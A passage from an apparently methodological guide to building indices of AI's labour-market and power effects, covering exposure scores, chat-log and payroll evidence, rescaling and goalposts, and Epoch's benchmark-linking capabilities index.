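- *E1*: a general-purpose AI system can do so by itself.
- *E2*: the saving would need additional software or a connection to the organisation's own systems.
- *E3*: the saving depends on AI's ability to handle images.

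Eloundou and colleagues used both human raters and GPT-4, the OpenAI model of the time, and later studies have mostly used GPT-4's ratings. Each class then gets a credit, $\beta$, which is 1 for E1, 0 for E0, and a half for E2 and E3. The half is a convention, and the formula below leaves it as a symbol, $\delta$:

$$\beta = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if E1} \\ \delta & \text{if E2 or E3} \\ 0 & \text{if E0} \end{cases} \qquad \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

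The exposure of occupation $k$ is the weighted sum of the credits of its tasks:

$$\varepsilon_k = \sum_i \pi_{k,i}\,\beta_{k,i}$$

In the version that Mouchel and colleagues use, $\pi_{k,i}$ is the estimated share of working time that task $i$ takes up. Eloundou and colleagues weighted tasks by whether O\*NET lists them as core or supplemental. Either way, an exposure score is itself a small composite index, with tasks as its indicators. An invented legal assistant would score 0.55:

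| Task | Share of time | Class | Credit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting standard letters | 0.30 | E1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Searching the firm's own case files | 0.40 | E2 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Checking scanned exhibits | 0.10 | E3 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Meeting clients in person | 0.20 | E0 | 0 | 0 |

A score of 0.55 doesn't mean that AI can do 55 percent of the job, or that 55 percent of legal assistants will lose their jobs. It doesn't measure the time saved either, because a task that AI lets someone finish in half the time counts the same as one it finishes in seconds, and a 45 percent saving counts for nothing. Lund and colleagues point out in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) that the published scores describe what a language model of early 2023 could feasibly do with an American list of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues discussed those limits, but many people who reuse the scores don't mention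 them.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compares the ratings with what people do with its model, Claude, and finds that 68 percent of use falls on tasks with a credit of 1 and 3 percent on tasks with a credit of 0. By Mouchel and colleagues' count, GPT-4 put only 13.5 percent of tasks in E1, so use is heavily concentrated in the highest-rated tasks. This supports using the ratings to predict where people will try AI first, but not to predict layoffs.

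### Changing the rater

Exposure scores should depend little on which AI model does the rating if exposure is a stable property of a job. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) tested this by giving three newer models the same rubric and tasks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports that the models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. They agreed on 57 to 73 percent of task labels, and their mean exposure scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference.

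Gemini gave the lowest ratings of job exposure to AI and Claude the highest, according to the Financial Times. GPT-4 rated economists 10 percent exposed, GPT-5 just over 50 percent, and Claude 80 percent. Claude rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed on the grounds that AI could manage people, while Gemini rated the same jobs very low.

Published summaries disagree about what the 14 and 51 percent measure. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* calls them shares of the average job's tasks, and gives a wider range, 3 to 51 percent, for the share of occupations at high risk. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin herself calls them shares of occupations with high direct exposure. They are probably shares of tasks, since the paper's abstract applies the 3.6-fold difference to mean exposure. An index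 builder who copied the figure from a press summary could easily enter the wrong quantity.

The choice of rater also changed findings about employment. Yin and colleagues compared workers in more and less exposed occupations before and after AI tools spread. The estimated effect on individuals varied 2.4-fold between raters, and a county-level estimate went from significantly negative to positive but statistically insignificant. With the same employment data, a researcher could therefore have reported either that AI was reducing employment or that it had no significant effect, depending on the rater.

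Other studies have found much closer agreement. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job adverts, fourteen AI models rated exposure, and the reliability of a single model's ratings was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* used its own rubric, which rated whether AI could learn a job's tasks by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The occupation scores of three models from 2026 correlated at about 0.97.

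Raters can correlate highly and still give very different scores. If one rater scores three jobs at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and another scores them at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation is 1. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found much the same pattern in British data, where the share of jobs above an exposure of 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent depending on the AI rater. It therefore used percentile ranks instead of levels. Ranks can also disagree, and Northwestern University reports that the rankings in Yin and colleagues' test barely correlated. That test used older models and a rubric from 2023, so a more explicit rubric may account for part of the difference.

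Ranks are enough for comparing more exposed jobs with less exposed ones. But like the country rankings in the first section, they can't show a change that affects every job at once. An index of change has to measure levels, which raters disagree about most.

### The credit for software that does not exist yet

People who agree about AI still disagree about which tasks are exposed to it. Mouchel and colleagues had seven openly available models rate every task under an updated rubric, with recent news and research passages to consult. Six of the seven put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 had in 2023, when it put 13.5 percent there. The newer models put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in E2 or E3, the classes that earn half credit, compared with 41.4 percent for GPT-4.

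The half credit therefore decides a great deal. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated how many American workers are in occupations with an exposure above 0.5, in millions, for different values of $\delta$:

| Credit for E2 and E3 ($\delta$) | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Seven models, equal weights | Seven models, weights fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
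| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The first column ranges from about 4 percent of American employment to about 57 percent, though AI and jobs are the same in every row. The fitted index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings at a credit of 0.5, but more at 0.25. A newspaper could therefore use the same data to report that exposure has fallen or risen since 2023.

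Half of the invented legal assistant's job is in E2 or E3, so the score is 0.30 if those tasks get no credit, 0.425 with a quarter, 0.55 with a half and 0.80 with full credit. The assistant becomes an "exposed worker" once the credit passes 0.4, which takes the score above 0.5. Under GPT-4's ratings, the number of exposed workers more than triples when the credit rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so many real occupations must also have scores near the threshold.

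Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle the right credit, because it expresses how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today. That seems right for a measure of what AI might do one day. For a measure of what AI can do now, an index builder could narrow the question by checking whether the missing software is already on sale, though checking thousands of tasks would take a lot of work.

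Fitting the index to observed use doesn't remove the judgement either. Only 7.6 percent of the matched tasks showed enough Claude use to count, so the fitting procedure favoured whichever model rated most cautiously, and Qwen3 received just over half of the weight. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 under GPT-4's ratings to 0.21 in the fitted index, while the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89.

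### Do the scores measure AI or desk work?

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, raises a more basic doubt about what these scores measure. He compared 773 occupations on GPT-4's scores and on AIOE, an older index that Edward Felten and colleagues built in 2021 from people's ratings of how closely AI applications relate to human abilities. AIOE had a correlation of 0.85 with how much each occupation relies on cognitive ability, and GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.70. On both measures, more exposed occupations paid more, but when Rai compared occupations with similar cognitive content, the more exposed ones paid less.

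Some overlap between language model exposure scores and cognitive work is unavoidable, because the models work with text. This overlap makes it hard to use the scores to isolate AI's effect. If interest rates rose and companies cut office staff, employment in "exposed" occupations would fall relative to the rest, and AI would appear to be the cause. A change in remote work could have a similar effect, since the exposure score in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* correlated at 0.54 with whether a job can be done from home.

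Michael Webb built a third score by comparing the text of AI patents with job descriptions. Its correlation with cognitive content is only 0.13, and it is essentially unrelated to AIOE and to GPT-4's score, so the three probably don't all measure the same thing. Rai doesn't present Webb's score as the correct one, because nobody has yet tested whether it measures AI exposure any better.

### What chat logs add

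Records of real use seem clearly better than guesses about what AI could do. The best-known source is the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies anonymised Claude conversations by O\*NET task and records whether people were handing work over (automation) or working alongside the model (augmentation). Anthropic has released five rounds of data covering December 2024 to February 2026, and the three most recent rounds distinguish consumer use from use by business customers.

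Anthropic also combines its logs with the older exposure ratings into one score. According to Mouchel and colleagues, a task counts only if the logs contain at least 100 uses of it and GPT-4 rated it at least 0.5 in 2023. Tasks that qualify score between 0.5 and 1, with higher scores for more automated use. A task that GPT-4 rated E0 scores zero, however often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that such hybrid scores cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption because they are partly based on theoretical exposure. An index that included both an exposure score and a hybrid score would count the same ratings twice.

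The people in the logs are also unusual. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical occupations produce 32 percent of consumer Claude conversations and 52 percent of those from business customers, but make up 3.4 percent of American employment. Food preparation workers are 8.8 percent of employment and account for 0.7 percent of conversations. For any occupation $o$ on platform $p$, the ratio

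$$\psi_{o,p} = \frac{\text{share of conversations}}{\text{share of employment}}$$

shows how over-represented it is. For computer and mathematical jobs on consumer Claude it is about 9.4, and for food preparation about 0.08.

Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of exposure score affects estimates of changes in employment. Using American census survey data for 2015 to 2024, with 13.1 million observations of workers, they estimated how employment changed in more exposed occupations after 2022. They repeated the estimate with ten versions of the exposure score, drawn from Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, and kept the data, controls and method fixed. All ten estimates were negative, but the largest was 1.9 times the smallest. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation (a typical gap between occupations) went with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points with the earliest consumer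 Claude data and 0.22 points with the latest data.

A separate comparison used two versions of the score, one built from a vendor's consumer logs and the other from the same vendor's business logs. In each round of data, the consumer version gave a significant negative estimate, while the business version gave a positive estimate that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

They then divided each occupation's score by $\psi$, so that occupations in the logs are weighted in proportion to the workforce. The estimate from Anthropic's hybrid score shrank by 93 percent, from 0.14 points to about 0.01. The estimate from Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, shrank by 42 percent and remained significant. The most exposed jobs also changed, from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service staff, office clerks and cashiers.

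Yin and Ogut acknowledge that this correction adjusts for which occupations use a platform, but not for which people within an occupation use it or for which tasks. They treat the original and corrected estimates as the two ends of a range, and even that relies on an assumption about the direction of the remaining bias. Still, most readers would never notice the choice of whether to apply the correction, and it changes the estimate by a factor of 1.9. The correction shows that much of the apparent effect of AI on jobs came from differences in platform use between occupations.

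The logs can also miss displacement. When a company replaces a copywriter with an automated system, the copywriter stops using a chatbot at work. An occupation that AI had eliminated would leave no conversations in the logs. Yin and Ogut conclude that use-based measures are better at capturing how AI helps the remaining users than how it replaces workers.

Surveys of workers avoid the problem of unrepresentative users because researchers choose whom to ask. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans about AI use by occupation and task. They found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in use, but far from all. Workers use generative AI in many occupations, but in most of them fewer than half do. They also found that classifying chat logs assigns too many conversations to generic tasks. Yin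 and Ogut, citing related work by Bick and his co-authors, note that more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are classified under "edit written materials or documents", while only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations that list that task.

A survey has too few people in each detailed occupation to replace the logs entirely. It also can't show what a firm has done with AI. A company where half the staff privately use a chatbot may need as many people as before, whereas one that has rebuilt its customer service around an AI system probably doesn't, even if its remaining employees never open a chatbot. Data on adoption by firms would be the most useful of the three layers before displacement, because researchers could compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. But firms choose whether to adopt, and those that are growing fast or desperate to cut costs may be more likely to.

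### What employment records show

The most discussed evidence on outcomes comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that ADP observed continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups by GPT-4's scores of their exposure to AI.

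They find no widespread job displacement across the economy. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4 percent. Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. In the two most exposed groups their employment fell by about 11 percent, and in the other three it grew by about 10 percent. The headline figure compares the two:

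$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} = 0.19$$

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. This does not mean that 19 percent of young workers have lost their jobs, because the shortfall also grows when young people take less exposed jobs instead. Suppose there are 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten who would have become programmers become electricians. The groups are now 90 and 110, and the shortfall is 18 percent rather than 10 because each switch both shrinks the exposed group and enlarges the group it is compared with. Just as many young people have work as before, although some of the ten may have lost a great deal.

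Some of the evidence that AI is causing the gap is fairly strong. The gap has grown since the first version of the study in August 2025, long after interest rates peaked. It remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or control for remote work. It appears mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it alongside their own work. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce that difference. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which fits the idea that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from practice.

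However, the gap shrinks when the researchers control for the education that occupations require. Either something other than AI has hurt graduates, or AI affects jobs through the education they require, and we can't tell which from the data. Some of the divergence also predates ChatGPT, which is the central objection in Frank and colleagues' *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and later fell below it. They still present their findings as descriptive facts, not as estimates of what AI caused.

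The ADP sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, and the employment gap for young workers is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) finds the difference mostly in education, health care and public administration.

Studies of national data have mostly found no sign that AI is displacing workers. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) examined the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations would fall. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix changed slightly faster than in earlier periods, but the acceleration had begun before AI was in wide use. Measures of AI exposure, automation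 and augmentation showed no relation to employment or unemployment. A later update reached the same conclusion, according to Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, when they thought AI use at work might for the first time be common enough to show up in it. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one as unemployed raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

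These results conflict less than they appear to. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no economy-wide displacement, and the occupational mix is an insensitive measure of a change in one age group. If four in every 100 workers are young and in exposed jobs, a 19 percent shortfall in that group amounts to less than one worker in 100, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the mix. Unemployment can also stay level while young people move to less exposed occupations. The disagreement is over whether the payroll gap is as large nationally as in the ADP sample and how much of it is due to AI. On current evidence, a gap for young workers in exposed jobs seems likely, but its size is uncertain, and mass displacement had not happened by mid-2026.

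Anyone using this series in an index also has to watch for changes in its definition. Earlier versions of the study led with an estimate that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, which was 13 percent in July 2025. The revised version leads with the simpler measure, which was 15 percent for the same month and is 19 percent now. Splicing the old headline figure to the new one would show the gap widening by six points, when it widened by four on a consistent measure.

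### What a layoff count misses

The payroll data suggest measuring hiring before layoffs, although layoffs are the most visible form of displacement and the easiest to count. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and much less from more people leaving or losing their jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 junior accountants, of whom 20 leave each year for other jobs and are normally replaced. If the firm buys an AI system and stops hiring, it has 80 juniors after one year and 64 after two, without laying off anybody. The people who would have filled the 36 lost jobs have been displaced, probably without knowing it.

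Hiring measured from payrolls is harder to inflate than the number of job adverts. Adverts should drop when employers stop seeking workers, but AI also makes adverts easier to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that it leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling.

Job-loss statistics also don't capture slower pay growth. Someone on $50,000 who gets a 1 percent rise each year instead of 3 percent earns about $3,100 a year less after three years. The evidence on pay is less consistent than the evidence on hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little sign of adjustment through base pay, which excludes bonuses and company shares. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, use national surveys and find that AI's positive effects on wage growth and hours have become markedly weaker since language models arrived.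 They also find that job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for workers with high exposure and adoption than for others. Less switching matters for pay because people often get a rise by moving to a new employer. The investment firm Apollo's *Impact of AI on U.S. Labor Market* (2026) reports that pay has been squeezed in highly exposed occupations since 2023. However, it measures exposure by actual use, and Yin and Ogut's results are a reason to check findings based on usage against more than one platform.

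Trackers of unemployment claims update quickly and use administrative records. Comparing claims from occupations more and less exposed to AI can give an early sign of layoffs. Like any layoff count, these trackers miss reductions in hiring. In the United States, people generally need recent earnings to claim, so the trackers also miss graduates who never found a first job. Claims don't show whether AI caused a layoff, and employers' explanations are unreliable because employers have an interest in how the cuts look.

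Surveys can measure displacement directly by asking workers about it. In a YouGov poll in August 2026, about 3 percent of workers said they had lost a job to AI. That figure could be too high, since workers may blame AI for layoffs with another cause, or too low, since people seldom learn why a company didn't replace them after they left or never called them back. A question about lost jobs also leaves out anyone who lost hours or a pay rise. Repeating the poll with the same wording could still show a trend, provided that news coverage of AI doesn't change how readily people blame it.

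### Which layers can go into a displacement index

Only lost employment should contribute to the displacement score. Suppose an index averages mean exposure to AI with a measure of lost employment, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If a newer AI model rates exposure at 0.50 where the old one gave 0.30, and lost employment stays at 0.10, the index rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The increase would reflect progress in AI, or merely a change of rater, rather than more displacement.

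Exposure scores can still be useful outside the sum, for sorting occupations into groups and comparing the groups' outcomes, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do. The builder should fix one version of the scores at the start so that occupations don't switch groups partway through, and repeat the calculation with scores from several AI models and with different weights for E2 and E3. If the groups' outcomes differ under only one set of scores, the difference should be reported in a footnote.

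Measures of AI use and adoption are better reported alongside the index than included in it. More use can mean that workers are losing ground or that they are becoming more productive, and a single total can't count it as both. Reported separately, these measures can help show whether AI caused a fall in hiring. The case is stronger if automation rose in the same occupations just before the fall, and weaker if nobody in those occupations uses AI. Worker surveys are the better source for these measures, and chat logs can add detail once the builder has reweighted them to match the workforce.

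The score would combine hiring, layoffs, hours and pay growth in exposed occupations, each compared with less exposed ones. These are formative indicators, as defined in the previous section, because a worker can lose hours without losing pay per hour, or never be hired at all. Hiring should be included because that is where the payroll gap has appeared. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already publishes some of the data the index would need, by age and exposure.

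Comparing employment in jobs that are more and less exposed to AI makes AI a more plausible explanation for a gap but doesn't prove it. An index builder who can't rule out remote work, interest rates or a surplus of graduates should label the series "employment gap in exposed occupations" and use "displacement" only where firms' adoption data link the lost work to AI.

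## Putting indicators on a common scale that holds over time

Hiring and pay figures need goalposts like any other indicator, and the first section gave little justification for the ones in the worked example. Different goalposts would have made the index rise faster or slower, and some ways of choosing them change figures the publisher has already released.

### Three ways to rescale

The OECD handbook lists nine methods of normalisation, and three of them cover most of what an AI index needs. Min-max scaling is the method from the worked example. Many published indices use the lowest and highest values in their own data as the goalposts:

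$$I_t = \frac{x_t - \min(x)}{\max(x) - \min(x)}$$

Standardisation produces z-scores, which measure how far a value lies from the average, in units of the standard deviation (a typical distance from the average):

$$I_t = \frac{x_t - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x}$$

Distance to a reference divides each value by a chosen benchmark, such as a target, a leading country or the same country's figure in an earlier year:

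$$I_t = \frac{x_t}{x_{ref}}$$

The methods treat extreme values very differently. The table shows each method applied to invented figures for AI companies' political spending in five countries, including one outlier. The middle country is the reference.

| Spending | Min-max | z-score | Ratio to middle country | Min-max after taking logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 0 | −0.54 | 0.33 | 0 |
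| $20m | 0.01 | −0.51 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| $30m | 0.02 | −0.49 | 1 | 0.24 |
| $40m | 0.03 | −0.46 | 1.33 | 0.30 |
| $1,000m | 1 | 2.00 | 33.3 | 1 |

Min-max scaling compresses the first four countries into 3 percent of the scale, although one of them spends four times as much as another. Z-scores compress them too, and they don't cap the outlier's score, so it can greatly shift an average of several indicators. Ratios preserve the proportions, but a score of 33 would far outweigh any indicator that varies between 0.9 and 1.1. Logarithms keep the differences between the smaller countries visible but make the outlier look less extreme than it is.

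Some index builders cap outliers before rescaling. The Environmental Sustainability Index lowers any value above the 97.5th percentile to that percentile. This makes sense when an extreme value is probably an error. In an index of concentrated power, though, extreme values are often what the index is meant to detect. Capping the market share of the one firm that supplies most of the world's AI accelerators would hide that concentration.

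Another weakness of ratios is that they only make sense when zero means "none", as it does for dollars or jobs. The handbook illustrates this with temperature and humidity in two countries, dividing each figure by the leading country's and averaging the results. One country's score rises slightly between 2003 and 2004 when temperatures are in Celsius, but falls when they are in Fahrenheit. Min-max scaling and z-scores give the same result in either unit.

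### Goalposts act as weights

In a weighted sum, a rise of one unit in a raw figure changes the index by

$$\frac{w_q}{b_q - a_q}$$

The weight $w_q$ and the distance between the goalposts therefore matter equally, but most readers look only at the weight. In the worked example, all three weights are one third. A fall of one percentage point in labour's share of income adds 0.017 to the index, and so does a rise of three points in the top owners' share of computing capacity or an extra $10 million of political spending. If national income is $5 trillion, one point of it is $50 billion a year, so $10 million of political spending raises the index as much as workers losing $50 billion a year. Few people would defend that equivalence, and readers cannot see it in a table that lists only the weights.

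Suppose the builder raises the upper goalpost for political spending from $200 million to $400 million. The spending score falls from 0.25 to 0.125 for 2024 and from 0.75 to 0.375 for 2026. The index now rises by 0.17 between the two years, from 0.29 to 0.45, instead of by 0.25. Halving the weight on spending and leaving the other weights alone would have had the same effect.

In *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues changed the minimum and maximum thresholds in two published indices, the Environmental Performance Index and the Digital Economy and Society Index. They kept the data and weights the same and found that the rankings could change considerably. Indicators with narrow ranges had more influence than their weights suggested. They list 15 other indices that use such thresholds and could have the same problem.

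Z-scores don't solve this, because they replace the range with the standard deviation, which also depends on how much each indicator varied. Over the three years of the worked example, computing capacity and labour's share have identical z-scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A 12-point rise in the owners' share counts as much as a one-point fall in labour's share only because the two figures happened to move by those amounts.

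### Why a scale from the data can't track change

Goalposts taken from the data are a bigger problem when the index covers one country over time. In the worked example, all three indicators moved steadily towards the companies. If the lowest and highest values of the three years serve as goalposts, every indicator scores 0 in 2024 and 1 in 2026, and so does the index. Because these scores depend only on the direction of the changes, the index would also rise from 0 to 1 if labour's share had fallen by a hundredth of a point and the other two indicators had barely moved.

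The past also changes when new data arrive. Suppose political spending reaches $300 million in 2027 and nothing else moves. The range for spending is now $50 million to $300 million, so the $150 million of 2026 scores 0.4 instead of 1:

$$CI_{2026} = \frac{1 + 1 + 0.4}{3} = 0.8$$

The publisher had reported 1.0 for 2026. A minister who quoted that figure would look wrong, although nothing about 2026 has changed. The OECD handbook acknowledges that when the goalposts cover all countries and years, a new year of data can move them, and the builder then has to recalculate the old scores to keep them comparable.

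### Fixing the scale and changing it openly

The simplest remedy is to fix the goalposts in advance and publish a reason for each. A share has natural limits at 0 and 100 percent. For labour's share of income, the highest and lowest figures recorded in comparable countries would be defensible goalposts. Political spending in dollars has no natural upper limit, so a maximum of $200 million is as arbitrary as one of $400 million. An index builder could instead use AI companies' share of all political spending, which can't exceed 100 percent and doesn't rise with inflation.

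Fixed goalposts can still be too narrow. With an upper goalpost of $200 million, the 2027 value of $300 million scores 1.5. The index is 0.83 if the builder allows that score and 0.66 if it is capped at 1. A cap keeps scores within the scale, but the index would then be the same for $300 million as for $3 billion. For tracking change, it's better to let the score pass 1 and raise the upper goalpost in the next version.

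A base year is the other common way to fix a scale. Each indicator starts at 1, and later values are ratios to the start. With 2024 as the base, computing concentration reaches 1.20 in 2026, labour's share 1.02 (inverted, so that a fall raises it) and political spending 3.00. Spending accounts for 90 percent of the index's rise. This method gives the most influence to indicators that started small and grew fast. Political spending also usually peaks around elections, so a base year without one makes all the later figures look large.

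Every index eventually needs a new version, because data sources close and definitions improve. The builder should then calculate both versions for at least one year. If the old version gives 0.58 for 2026, and the new one gives 0.50 for 2026 and 0.55 for 2027, the index rose by 10% under the new method. Linking the two gives 0.58 × 1.1, or about 0.64, for 2027. Without the overlap, a reader would see a fall from 0.58 to 0.55. Linking assumes that the old and new versions would have moved in proportion, so it works better for a change of data source than for a change in what the index measures.

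Changing an index's scale can change a country's score even when the underlying figure stays the same, as happened with the Human Development Index. In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme changed the index's indicators, goalposts and averaging rule at the same time. The goalposts for life expectancy had been 25 and 85 years. The Programme reduced the lower one to 20 and set the upper one at the highest figure any country had recorded since 1980, which was Japan's 83.2 years. By the 2013 report, Japan's figure had risen to 83.6, and the upper goalpost rose with it. In 2014, the Programme returned to a fixed 85. A country whose life expectancy stayed at 70 years would have scored 0.750 on this indicator before the revision, 0.791 in 2010, 0.786 in 2013 and 0.769 from 2014.

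The Programme recalculates earlier years with each report's method and warns readers not to compare figures from different editions. According to Kelemen and colleagues, a 2010 study of the index by Kovacevic and Aguña described the choice of normalisation as implicit weighting and attributed part of the uncertainty in the scores to the lower goalposts.

Builders should also keep every dated release available, so that anyone can check what the index showed when someone cited it. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for one of its datasets records the dates when staff clarified which models count as "frontier" and updated the formula for training power draw. An index of AI and power could likewise record every change of goalpost or source.

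### Growth and ceilings in AI data

Many AI series grow exponentially, and a scale in raw units distorts them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter doubles about every nine months. A series that doubles four times in three years ends at 16 times its starting value. With goalposts at 1 and 16, it scores 0.07, 0.20, 0.47 and 1 after each doubling. More than half of the movement falls in the last nine months, and it looks like a sudden acceleration although the growth rate never changed. Taking logarithms first gives equal steps of 0.25:

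$$I_t = \frac{\ln x_t - \ln a}{\ln b - \ln a}$$

Logarithms suit quantities for which a doubling matters about as much at any size. Computing capacity is a reasonable candidate, and so is money, which is why the Human Development Index uses the logarithm of income. Logarithms don't suit counts of people who have lost their jobs, since the ten-thousandth person is as badly off as the first. A logarithmic scale also needs a lower goalpost above zero, because zero has no logarithm.

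The choice of scale affects the results of the worked example. If political spending has goalposts of $10 million and $1 billion on a logarithmic scale, the index rises by 0.08 in the first year and 0.09 in the second, compared with 0.09 and 0.16 on the original scale. Most of the acceleration reported in the first section came from measuring spending in dollars rather than proportions. Neither scale is wrong, so a builder who wants to report an acceleration should check that it appears on both.

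Shares have the opposite problem, because they are capped at 100 percent. If the top five owners' share of computing capacity rises from 98 to 99 percent, the score barely moves, even though everyone else's share has halved. One remedy is to use the odds, $p/(1-p)$, which rise from 49 to 99. The logarithm of the odds stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where large relative changes barely move a plain percentage.

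Models reach the top scores on AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what they can do, within a few years and sometimes within months. Index developers then have to replace the benchmarks, so the measure changes along with what it measures. Chat logs also change as a measure when a platform attracts different users. EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index in October, with two new benchmarks and three upgraded ones. One model's score on version 4 is therefore not directly comparable with another's on version 5.

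### Linking a changing set of tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, deals with this more systematically. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, with no information about release dates, companies or computing power.

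In a hypothetical case, an easy test has difficulty 130 and a hard one has difficulty 170, both with a slope of 0.1. An old model with an ECI of 130 scores 50 percent on the easy test, and a new model with an ECI of 170 scores 50 percent on the hard test. These two models have no test in common, but a third model, with an ECI of 150, was run on both tests and scored 88 percent on the easy one and 12 percent on the hard one. Its two scores show how far apart the tests are, and therefore how far apart the old and new models are. Index builders use the same idea when they run the old and new versions of an index side by side for a year.

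The formula alone doesn't fix the scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that the predicted scores stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you multiply them all by a constant and divide the slopes by the same constant. Epoch AI therefore sets two anchors by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These serve as goalposts, but neither is a limit, and most recent leading models score above 150.

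Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models as the current inputs. Epoch AI keeps old tests that every new model passes, because they connect today's models to those of 2023. It rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing earns zero, and it corrects for known faults in the tests. For example, the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had a 43 percent error rate in its first three tiers, so Epoch AI rescales those scores to make the best achievable result count as full marks. If a model has been tested on both versions, only its score on the second counts.

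Epoch AI's scale is the best available example of one that survives a change of instrument, but its past scores still change. Epoch AI warns that a model's score can shift slightly when others' results arrive, since it estimates all scores jointly. Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the model's score in November was 169. Gemini 3 Pro has 153.06 in one Epoch table and 153.99 in another. In November 2026 Epoch AI also changed its statistical method, and Bogaart and colleagues put the average shift at about one point for models stronger than GPT-4. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is about a month of progress and Astra's three are about two and a half months. Shifts of this size are tolerable for a trend over years, but they could reverse the order of two close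 competitors.

If a model gets everything right, the formula can't determine how far its ability exceeds the test's difficulty. Epoch AI replaces 100 percent with 99.9 percent before the calculation, and Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. They might, because on a test with a slope of 0.1, an expected score of 99 percent corresponds to a model 46 points above the difficulty, and 99.9 percent to one 69 points above it.

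The method has two further limits. Links are weakest at the top of the scale, where few models have made any progress on the newest tests, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of those tests. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions, which is another effect that a table of weights would not show.

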